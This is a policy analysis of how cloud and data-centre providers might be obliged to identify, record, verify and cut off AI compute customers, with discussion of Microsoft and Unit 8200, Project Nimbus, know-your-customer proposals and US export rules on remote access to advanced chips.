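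A company's responsibilities under the Principles depend on how closely it is involved in the harm. It may cause harm itself, contribute to harm caused by someone else, or be directly linked to harm through a product or a customer. If it contributes, it should stop and help repair the damage. If it is only linked, it should use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's conduct) and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

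Cloud providers will usually prefer to be in the "linked" category, since it carries no duty to compensate anyone. This is why the dispute over Microsoft's engineers matters. A provider that only rented storage to Unit 8200 has a good case that it was merely linked to the surveillance. The case that it contributed is much stronger if its staff helped design a protected area for recordings they understood to be intercepted calls. Microsoft denies having built the surveillance system or advised the unit on it. The Principles have no tribunal to settle the dispute.

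A cloud provider has unusually good leverage, because it can switch the service off. It can also sign that leverage away.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry include a finalised version of the contract, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which is +972 Magazine's version of a joint investigation with The Guardian and Local Call, carried by The Wire. The terms bar the companies from restricting how a range of Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their clouds, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. The Jerusalem Post adds that the companies may not suspend access even if Israel breaks their terms of use, which would rule out a step like Microsoft's.

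If the reports are accurate, Google's and Amazon's published acceptable-use policies barely constrain one of their most controversial customers. The public can read these policies but not the contract that overrides them, so outsiders cannot tell which other customers have negotiated similar terms.

According to the investigation, if a foreign court or investigator obtained Israeli data from either company and barred it from telling Israel, the company would secretly alert the Israeli government through a coded payment. If the company could not even indicate which country was involved, it would pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. Google and Amazon deny any legal wrongdoing, according to Android Authority. KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus* reports that a Google spokesperson had earlier said the deal was not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence.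 That statement describes the contract's purpose but does not commit Google to stopping an intelligence agency from using it for such work.

Microsoft said that its relationship with the Israeli defence ministry was a standard commercial one under its usual terms, so it was free to apply those terms. Self-governance can work only while a provider keeps that freedom, and a large enough customer can refuse to buy unless the provider gives it up.

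### Public pledges

Companies could limit this kind of bargaining by publicly promising how they will treat all customers. So far, their best-known pledges on AI concern the models they build, not the computing power they supply to others.

Nvidia joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, two months after Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other companies. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their own models before release, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nvidia sold chips to much of the industry, but the commitments did not require it to check who bought them or what the buyers trained. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit*, submitted to the British government's 2023 summit of that name, had a similar focus. In response to the government's question about policies for increasingly capable AI systems, it described how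 the company evaluates its own Titan models.

Nvidia has since gone further on its own by limiting how much revenue its cloud customers can earn from China and offering optional software for locating chips, but neither step binds other chip companies.

### Audits, penalties and competitors

Microsoft chose and paid Covington, the law firm that investigated it. The company published a summary of a few pages that didn't list the services it had disabled. An investigation like this is a reasonable way for a company to learn from a mistake, and Covington's findings did lead to a decision that lost Microsoft business. But outsiders can't check whether the investigators missed anything, or whether other customers are doing the same as Unit 8200.

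The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since asked an outside regulator to investigate, filing a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has jurisdiction because Microsoft's European headquarters are there. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, the council alleges that the processing of Palestinians' data facilitated war crimes and genocide. The commission's authority comes from data-protection law, so the complaint covers personal data, and a similar one would be little help against, say, a customer training a model to write malware.

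Private rules also impose no penalty on a provider that fails to enforce them. The Guardian reported that the surveillance system ran on Azure for about three years. Microsoft owed nothing for this under its own policies. Its executives had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. The penalty for the customer was also small. Israeli military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft cut it off, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit, citing surveillance misuse*.

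Competition is the harder problem, because a provider that refuses a customer loses the business, while the customer can move to a rival with looser rules. Ynet reported that up to 8,000 terabytes of data left Microsoft's Dutch data centre soon after The Guardian's article appeared, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. If the data did go there, Microsoft lost a customer and its suspension delayed the unit, but the surveillance could continue. Amazon's published rules forbid only unlawful monitoring, and the reported terms of Project Nimbus might have prevented Amazon from turning the unit away.

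## The case for legal duties to identify, record, verify and cut off

A law binding every provider would make it harder for a customer refused by one company to switch to a laxer one, at least within the same country. It would also protect stricter companies, which now lose business when they question customers closely. Supporters of such laws want providers to act as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that do part of a regulator's work by checking their own customers.

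Heim and colleagues argue that, under existing AI rules, regulators depend largely on what developers report about their own models and have few ways to find out whether a report is false or missing. A provider that rents out the machines has its own evidence, and its duties would supplement the developer's.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's work into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As securer, the provider protects customers' models and data from theft and sabotage. It controls the building, the hardware and the network, so it can guard the site, keep firmware up to date, separate one customer's work from another's and run firewalls. These measures are enough to stop most opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues think they are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They also fail if the customer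 is careless, because the customer decides which of its employees can access the model. American law already sets security requirements for data centres that hold health records or military data, and legislators could do the same for advanced AI. Customers want this protection anyway, so few providers would object to the principle.

As a record keeper, a provider retains what it learns from billing and maintenance: who the customer is, which chips the customer rented and for how long, and where the customer connected from. Officials could use aggregate figures to follow trends in AI development. After an incident, investigators could use a single account's records to find out who trained the model. Customers can lie about their names and disguise their internet addresses, but they can hardly falsify the number of chips and hours on their bill. But records are useful only once somebody reads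 them, as Microsoft's experience with its own records on Unit 8200 showed.

Verification means comparing what the customer has declared with what the provider can observe. Suppose developers must notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a customer that has rented enough compute for such a model says it is training several smaller ones. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim and, if it doesn't, ask for evidence, much as a bank asks about an unusual transfer. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They think providers could probably recognise a large training run without reading the customer's files, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

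A provider acting as an enforcer responds to violations, including ones discovered by the police or a regulator. It might hold back a large order until the customer proves it has notified the government, slow a suspicious job, stop only that job, or close the account. Closing an account is easy, and providers do it regularly. Providers cannot currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would have the government decide who may use compute at a given scale and let customers appeal. That would answer much of the civil-liberties objection to infrastructure companies acting as private censors, because the provider would carry out a public decision rather than its own.

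A customer can get around the last three roles by splitting its work among several providers, each of which sees only a fraction. Bank customers do the same to keep deposits below a reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues consider splitting the work impractical for the most advanced models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the one before, so if the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, and few providers have enough linked chips. But this reasoning applies only to a developer that wants the full tenfold increase. A developer that wanted only twice the threshold would need three providers. The regulator would also have to keep raising the threshold as models grew, or it would have more and more customers to watch.

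The roles are weakest when the provider isn't independent of the AI developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have had close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a provider profits from the developer's progress and may prefer not to notice a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for providers. These are sensible ideas, but they come close to regulating the largest AI companies directly, and using intermediaries was supposed to make regulating those companies easier.

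### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

The most detailed plan for identifying customers borrows from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are and who owns them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government impose similar duties on compute providers, but only for customers whose total compute exceeds a threshold. It suggests setting the threshold at first to roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, and reviewing it regularly. It estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a customer at that level could easily afford the paperwork.

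The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. It would receive a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. If the customer reached 100% without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a leading AI developer.

That expectation fits training better than inference. Chip-hours accumulate whatever the chips are doing, so a company that ran a popular chatbot on 10,000 H100s, without training any models, would pass 10^26 operations in under ten months at 40% utilisation. Egan and Heim left large-scale inference outside their proposal. A scheme based on total compute would therefore have to either cover many customers who aren't training advanced models or give providers a way to exclude them.

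A company above the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it) and give their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose.

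Some customers would be "high-risk", and the provider would have to report them to the government. Possible grounds include:

- an appearance on a US sanctions list or the Entity List;
- owners, directors or a board with strong ties to a country of concern;
- large flows of data to or from such a country;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models need.

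Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers could still serve customers they reported, except companies on the Entity List without a licence. Egan and Heim hoped the reports would show whether wider restrictions were necessary. They preferred this to a general ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. However, the grounds for reporting foreign ties are broad. A start-up could qualify because one of its managers is affiliated with a Chinese university, and if providers reported every such case, officials would have to read many reports about harmless customers.

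To catch structuring, providers would need to compare customer lists with one another, which could breach competition law. Egan and Heim suggest asking the US competition authorities for guidance and using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing any others. This works only if the customer uses the same identity with both companies, so it depends on the ownership checks to identify who owns any shell companies.

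Microsoft had already called for a legal duty of this kind. Its 2023 report, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, proposed a KYC programme for advanced AI, and Brad Smith made the same case to legislators. Complying would cost Microsoft little compared with its smaller rivals, which would also be bound by the duty. Egan and Heim welcomed the company's support but warned that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

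### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to creating such duties in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal on customer identification. The proposal would have carried out provisions of two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines anonymously, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning AI. The proposal covered only foreign customers because both orders relied for these provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

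| Part of the proposal | What a US provider of IaaS would have to do | Order behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Verify foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, and keep the records | 13984 |
| Foreign resellers | Make resellers abroad run the same checks, and drop those that do not | 14110 |
| Annual certification | Describe its programme to the department and confirm each year that it is up to date | 13984, with 14110 for resellers |
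| Special measures | Refuse or restrict accounts linked to countries or persons the department names | 13984 |
| Training reports | Report foreign customers' training of certain large models | 14110 |

Under the customer-identification clause, each provider would write its own programme to suit its size and risks. It would collect every foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of each connection. It would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was, and its programme would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it couldn't. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Bureau left out identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

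Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this clause had no compute threshold, so it would have applied to a foreigner renting one cheap server. The lack of a threshold was useful against hackers, but it also caused most of the industry's complaints about cost. The Bureau estimated that the rule would cost industry between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range was wide mainly because the Bureau did not know how many resellers the rule would cover. A provider could ask for an exemption from the identification duties if it ran a good programme against abuse, but it would still have to report large training runs.

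The reseller clause would have made American providers responsible for companies abroad that resell their services. A provider would have had ten days to produce a reseller's written programme if the department asked. If it knew that a reseller had not corrected a failing, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. However, the clause would not have covered Indosat in the Jakarta deal, because Indosat rents out its own machines rather than reselling an American cloud service. The Bureau also declined to treat foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers.

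In its annual certification, a provider would tell the department how many customers it had, list its foreign resellers and describe the tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs. It would also report the accounts it had failed to verify and when it planned to close them. The department could then inspect the provider or request an audit. These duties are more demanding than anything in the large providers' acceptable-use policies.

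Special measures would have let the Commerce Secretary order all American providers to refuse or restrict certain foreign customers. The Secretary would first have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a person had a pattern of using or reselling American services for malicious cyber activity, or that a country had a significant number of such people. A measure would have lasted at most a year unless the Secretary renewed it. The Bureau was inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. Its explanatory text gave 30 days after publication, but its draft regulation would not have required any provider to act for 180 days.

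The training clause would apply when a provider knew that a deal with a foreign customer resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty to report by choosing not to learn the facts. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run, the type of chip and the customer's measures to protect the finished model. The Bureau planned to publish the technical definition of such a model separately and update it as technology changed.

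In one of the Bureau's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on its own machines in somebody else's building. The company would have to report, but the building's owner would not. This puts the duty on the firm that can best see the work. However, the clause required only a report. Heim and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the orders explicitly obliged a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that the customer might later misuse.

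### What is left of the proposal

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the legal basis for the proposal's training reports and most of its reseller duties. He left his own Order 13984, from 2021, in place, so Commerce could still finish the customer-identification and special-measures clauses. That order also mentions people who rent from another customer, which might support some checks on resellers. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have followed.

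The revocation also ended a separate duty to report large computing clusters. Order 14110 had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness, to make companies disclose the location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold would take about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example needed only 29,000, so its cluster would have been far too small to report. Heim and colleagues recognised that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training advanced models.

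A president could revive the full scheme with a new order, but only for foreign customers and only during a declared emergency. Heim and colleagues thought checks on American developers would probably need new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information but doesn't clearly provide for continuing verification.

### California, Europe and export law

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have covered American customers too. SB 1047 was mainly about AI developers, but it also placed duties on anyone operating a cluster above the same limit of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

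- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- check this information again before each further use on that scale;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties combined record keeping, verification and the means of enforcement in one short section, and they applied only to very large customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether their use was risky. California's SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it places no equivalent duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE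 Act of December 2025 also concentrates on developers.

European law divides the duties similarly. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the company that rented out the chips does not have to confirm the figure. NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires cloud and data-centre companies to secure their systems and report significant incidents. The directive makes these companies securers in Heim and colleagues' sense, but does not make them verifiers of their customers' AI work.

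In the United States, customer checks have instead advanced through export controls. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a warning sign for companies providing IaaS to the government's KYC guidance for exporters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A companion rule introduced a KYC vetting form, along with reporting duties for companies that make and package advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier.

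The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, comes closer to a duty on cloud providers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies even when only a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, so a data centre can't comply without finding out who its large customers' parents are. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so a British or American company training the same model would not trigger it.

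### China's real-name rule

China already has a broad legal duty to identify cloud customers. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and messaging, and to refuse anyone who won't identify themselves. A 2022 law against telecoms and online fraud extended this requirement to server hosting and cloud services. Network operators must also keep certain logs for at least six months.

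The Chinese rule shows that identifying customers, including small ones, is administratively possible on a national scale. It is a poor model for AI oversight because it has no compute threshold and so does not distinguish a student's web server from a cluster training an advanced model. It also shows the privacy risk of a general register. Heim and colleagues point out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services when asked, and that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The safety of identity records depends on limits on who may see them, which is another reason to confine the duty to collect them to large companies.

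### One customer, from sign-up to suspension

Suppose Egan and Heim's scheme and the 2024 proposal were both law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A start-up in Singapore asks an American provider for 10,000 H100s for six months, saying it will run a customer-service chatbot. The provider collects its details and finds that an investor in Shenzhen owns 30% of the company, which makes him a beneficial owner. Neither he nor the company is on a sanctions list. At 40% utilisation, the order comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, so the provider opens the account.

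After 90 days the start-up orders another 20,000 chips and asks for fast connections between all 30,000. The expanded contract will take it past 10^26 operations, so the provider must now carry out the full checks on its directors, funding and purpose. The Chinese investor may make the start-up a high-risk customer that the provider must report. The order is also suspicious, because a chatbot doesn't normally need 30,000 tightly linked chips. The provider asks for an explanation, and the start-up says its plans are confidential.

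By this point the provider probably has "knowledge" of a possible training run under the 2024 proposal, and it must report within 15 days if the planned model meets the technical definition. If it had missed these signs, the running total would still have triggered warnings at 50% of the threshold around day 109 and at 80% around day 138. The start-up would pass the threshold around day 158.

Suspending the customer is harder. If the customer refuses to complete the identity checks, Egan and Heim's scheme would end its access at the threshold. If it completes them truthfully, the provider has reported a large customer with a Chinese shareholder, and having such a shareholder is not an offence. The Secretary could impose a special measure only with evidence of malicious cyber activity, and under the draft regulation the provider would then have 180 days to act, by which time the six-month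 contract would be over. The November 2026 rule would probably not apply either, since a 30% shareholder is not normally a parent company.

The provider could still suspend the start-up under its own contract, but that would be self-governance again. The law could require a suspension only if the customer had broken a rule, such as a duty to notify the government before training or to obtain a licence. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this by making enforcement depend on new legal powers. The government can learn about the run in time through identification and reporting, but these alone do not give anyone a reason to stop it.

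### Knowing who but not why

Critics can fairly object that knowing who a customer is reveals little about what it plans to do. Egan and Heim accept that providers will find it difficult to verify customers' stated plans, especially where confidential computing prevents the provider from seeing the data. Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was its customer but said it did not know what the unit was storing. An identity check also would not reveal that a respected company was about to train a dangerous model by mistake.

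The objection matters less for rules about people. A provider enforcing a sanctions list needs to know who the customer is and who owns it, whatever the computation is for. Identity also matters after an incident, when investigators need a person or company to question. Customers who know that the provider has verified their names have more reason to be careful, as long as they live where the courts can reach them. A front company for a foreign intelligence service has much less to fear and is also the customer most likely to have convincing documents.

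To apply rules about how compute is used, a provider has to consider the customer's identity together with the size of the order, the arrangement of the chips and the customer's earlier statements. In the Singapore example, the mismatch between running a chatbot and using 30,000 linked chips was more informative than the shareholder's nationality. Names and addresses alone would not have revealed that mismatch, even if the law had required them. The case for legal duties is therefore strongest where they require large customers to declare what they are doing and providers to check those declarations against their own records.

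## Export licences for rented computing power

Identity checks show a government who is renting chips but seldom give it a reason to stop the rental. A licence requirement makes the deal illegal until the government approves it. The United States has long used export licences to decide which foreign companies may buy its most advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required a licence to send those chips to a data centre abroad that will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

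The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) departs from a position the Bureau had held since 2009. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the Bureau takes comments afterwards.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, govern the movement of goods, software and technology. Sending a chip from California to Jakarta is an export. Sending it on from Jakarta to Shanghai is a re-export, and giving it a new user or a new use within Indonesia is an in-country transfer. An engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a chip in Jakarta does not export or re-export it, because the chip does not move.

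The Bureau considered cloud services in three advisory opinions, which are written answers about particular facts. In the first, from 2009, it found that "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'" when a customer sends abroad data it has produced on rented machines, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The customer was the exporter and had to obtain any required licence.

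The 2011 opinion applied this reasoning to a provider's staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as an export to that person's home country. But a cloud provider needed no licence for foreign technicians who could see its customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter. The 2014 opinion concerned software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. The Bureau found no export of software because the customers never received a copy.

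These were sensible answers to the questions asked. A Brazilian firm can do its accounts with American online software without receiving the software itself. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online-software industry grow quickly, since providers did not have to treat every session as a possible export. However, a company that trains an AI model on rented chips gets most of the benefit of owning them.

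The rules on renting computing power became important once the United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022. From November 2023 the restrictions also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, so selling a chip to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary required a licence. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force (Crowell & Moring, 2026). However, the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without a licence.

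The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip licences. Miller Chevalier notes that one of its aims was to restrict China's use of offshore data centres. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it.

### Customer checks by Chinese buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened export controls on chips but added conditions on remote use. The Bureau had previously presumed it would refuse applications to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews these applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied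 by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

The exporter must also show that American customers will not go short and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. Several further conditions concern the people who will use the chips over a network:

- The buyer must have know-your-customer procedures that keep out prohibited users, such as military and intelligence bodies.
- The exporter must give the Bureau a list of intended IaaS customers in China and seven other places, or with an ultimate parent there.
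- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass the weights of models trained on them (the learned numbers that make up a model) to users missing from the application, unless the Bureau agrees.
- The buyer must not give prohibited users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the first condition as requiring the chips' final recipients to vet their own customers. That gives a Chinese data centre roughly the role that Egan and Heim wanted for American cloud companies. The arrangement is much less promising in this case, because the exporter has to certify what the data centre will do after delivery, when neither the exporter nor the Bureau can switch the chips off. The Bureau can refuse the next shipment, but a Chinese cloud company still seems very unlikely to turn away the Chinese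 army because of an American regulation.

The January rule also did nothing about arrangements like the one in Jakarta, where the chips went to an Indonesian buyer.

### What the November rule requires

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It still requires licences for moving and using hardware, not for logging in to it. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. China is on that list and is the rule's main target. The section also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology.

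Any company in the supply chain may therefore need the licence. Had the rule applied to the Jakarta deal, Aivres would have needed one to sell the racks to Indosat, because Aivres had found the customer, INF Tech. Putting a reseller between Indosat and INF Tech would not have removed this requirement, because the rule covers indirect access. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not have removed it either. Export law often disregards a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster points out that this allowance does not apply here.

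"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the Bureau's 2024 proposal, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to find out. But the test is what the company knew at the time of the transaction. A chip seller has a defence if it asked proper questions and the buyer lied convincingly. Its defence would be weak if it had asked nothing of a new firm with no visible customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This goes further than the licence requirement. In the earlier Singapore example, the provider would have to find out about the Shenzhen investor's stake, even though that stake probably would not make a licence necessary.

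A later change of use can require a licence too. If a Thai data centre buys chips to serve Thai banks, and two years later a Chinese AI company asks to rent most of them, the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence for the new use, even though nobody ships anything. This duty falls on whoever holds the chips, for as long as the chips last, even if the holder bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule prevents companies from naming a harmless customer when the chips are exported and replacing it afterwards.

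Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos for users of a social network or products for visitors to an online shop, need no licence. The Bureau explains in its preamble that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to a company like ByteDance, but it complicates the rule because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore has to know something about what its customer is computing, not only who the customer is.

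Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly the Bureau processes applications. If they continue without a licence, they "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau will consider applications case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the January rule left under a presumption of refusal. Egan and Heim prefer rentals to exports because a provider can end a rental, which supports treating rentals more leniently.

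The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for companies. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For racks worth $100 million, as in Jakarta, it could reach $200 million. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Foreign companies also risk being placed on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving American exports. Either may deter a data centre operator more than a fine, because it would cut off the supply of new chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system.

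### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The rule treats computing power as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the total for all the chips involved. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second. There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days, so 760 chips would perform:

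760 × 3.96 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. It is less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which the same chips would take more than a year to reach. A customer that trained with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations, because the H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The chip's TPP would not change, since doubling the speed cancels out halving the bit length.

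The limit is low compared with the size of recent deals. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would be three times the limit even if they were no faster than H100s, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use would be about 47 times the limit. But the limit applies to capacity at any one time, not to the total amount of computation.

| Chips rented to one Chinese company | TPP | Operations at 40% utilisation | Licence? |
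|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in one data centre for two years | 11 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 700 H100s in each of three unlinked data centres for 90 days | 11 million each | 6.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 5,000 H100s in one data centre for one day | 79 million | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

The customer renting 5,000 chips for a day needs a licence, but the customer renting 700 chips for two years does not, even though the second uses a hundred times as much computation and passes the European threshold. Adding up chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed, would rank the two-year customer above the one-day customer. Training a model over two years has a drawback, though, because the model will probably be out of date when it is finished.

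The rule adds together "linked data centres", so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across its own network. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit, which is how many cloud companies run their sites. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

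Using several unconnected providers is a more realistic way to avoid a limit on each site. This works poorly for training a large model, since the chips must constantly exchange results, but well for running a finished one, because separate copies can answer separate users. The Bureau wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but a per-site limit is much better suited to restricting training.

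Lawyers describe the count in slightly different terms. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to computing power provided to "an entity" in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to power provided to "companies" there. If a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers, ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would put it over the limit.

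Because the rule depends on nationality, the limit also applies to some harmless work. If a Chinese carmaker wants to rent 800 H100s to simulate crashes, its compute suppliers need the Bureau's approval.

The rule's largest omission may be data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the new control as applying to data centres overseas, and a company in Virginia that buys its chips domestically does not export them. The rule therefore does not seem to require the company to get a licence to rent any number of those chips to a Chinese customer.

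### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others, and US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

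Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, subject to reports, which Stan says are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia once its supplier had met the reporting conditions, while YTL, the Malaysian conglomerate, would have to wait for a licence. The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, since American courts can reach an American parent's managers and assets, but it also favours American companies over local ones.

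The exemption does not extend to section 744.24. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would still come under that section if it rented more than the permitted amount to ByteDance. The Jakarta deal would now need approval both because the racks were going to an Indonesian company and because a Chinese company was going to use them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. During the debate, Bill Huizenga of Michigan supported it on the grounds that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able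 to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, leaving any licence requirement to rules written by the Bureau. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the definition includes chips that never left the United States, the Bureau could regulate remote use of data centres in Virginia.

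The definition is very broad, covering any foreigner and any item subject to the export regulations. It also includes access through negligence, although under the bill's text this does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime. At least one supporter, co-sponsor Michael Baumgartner, described the bill more narrowly, telling the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase does not appear in the text the House was debating.

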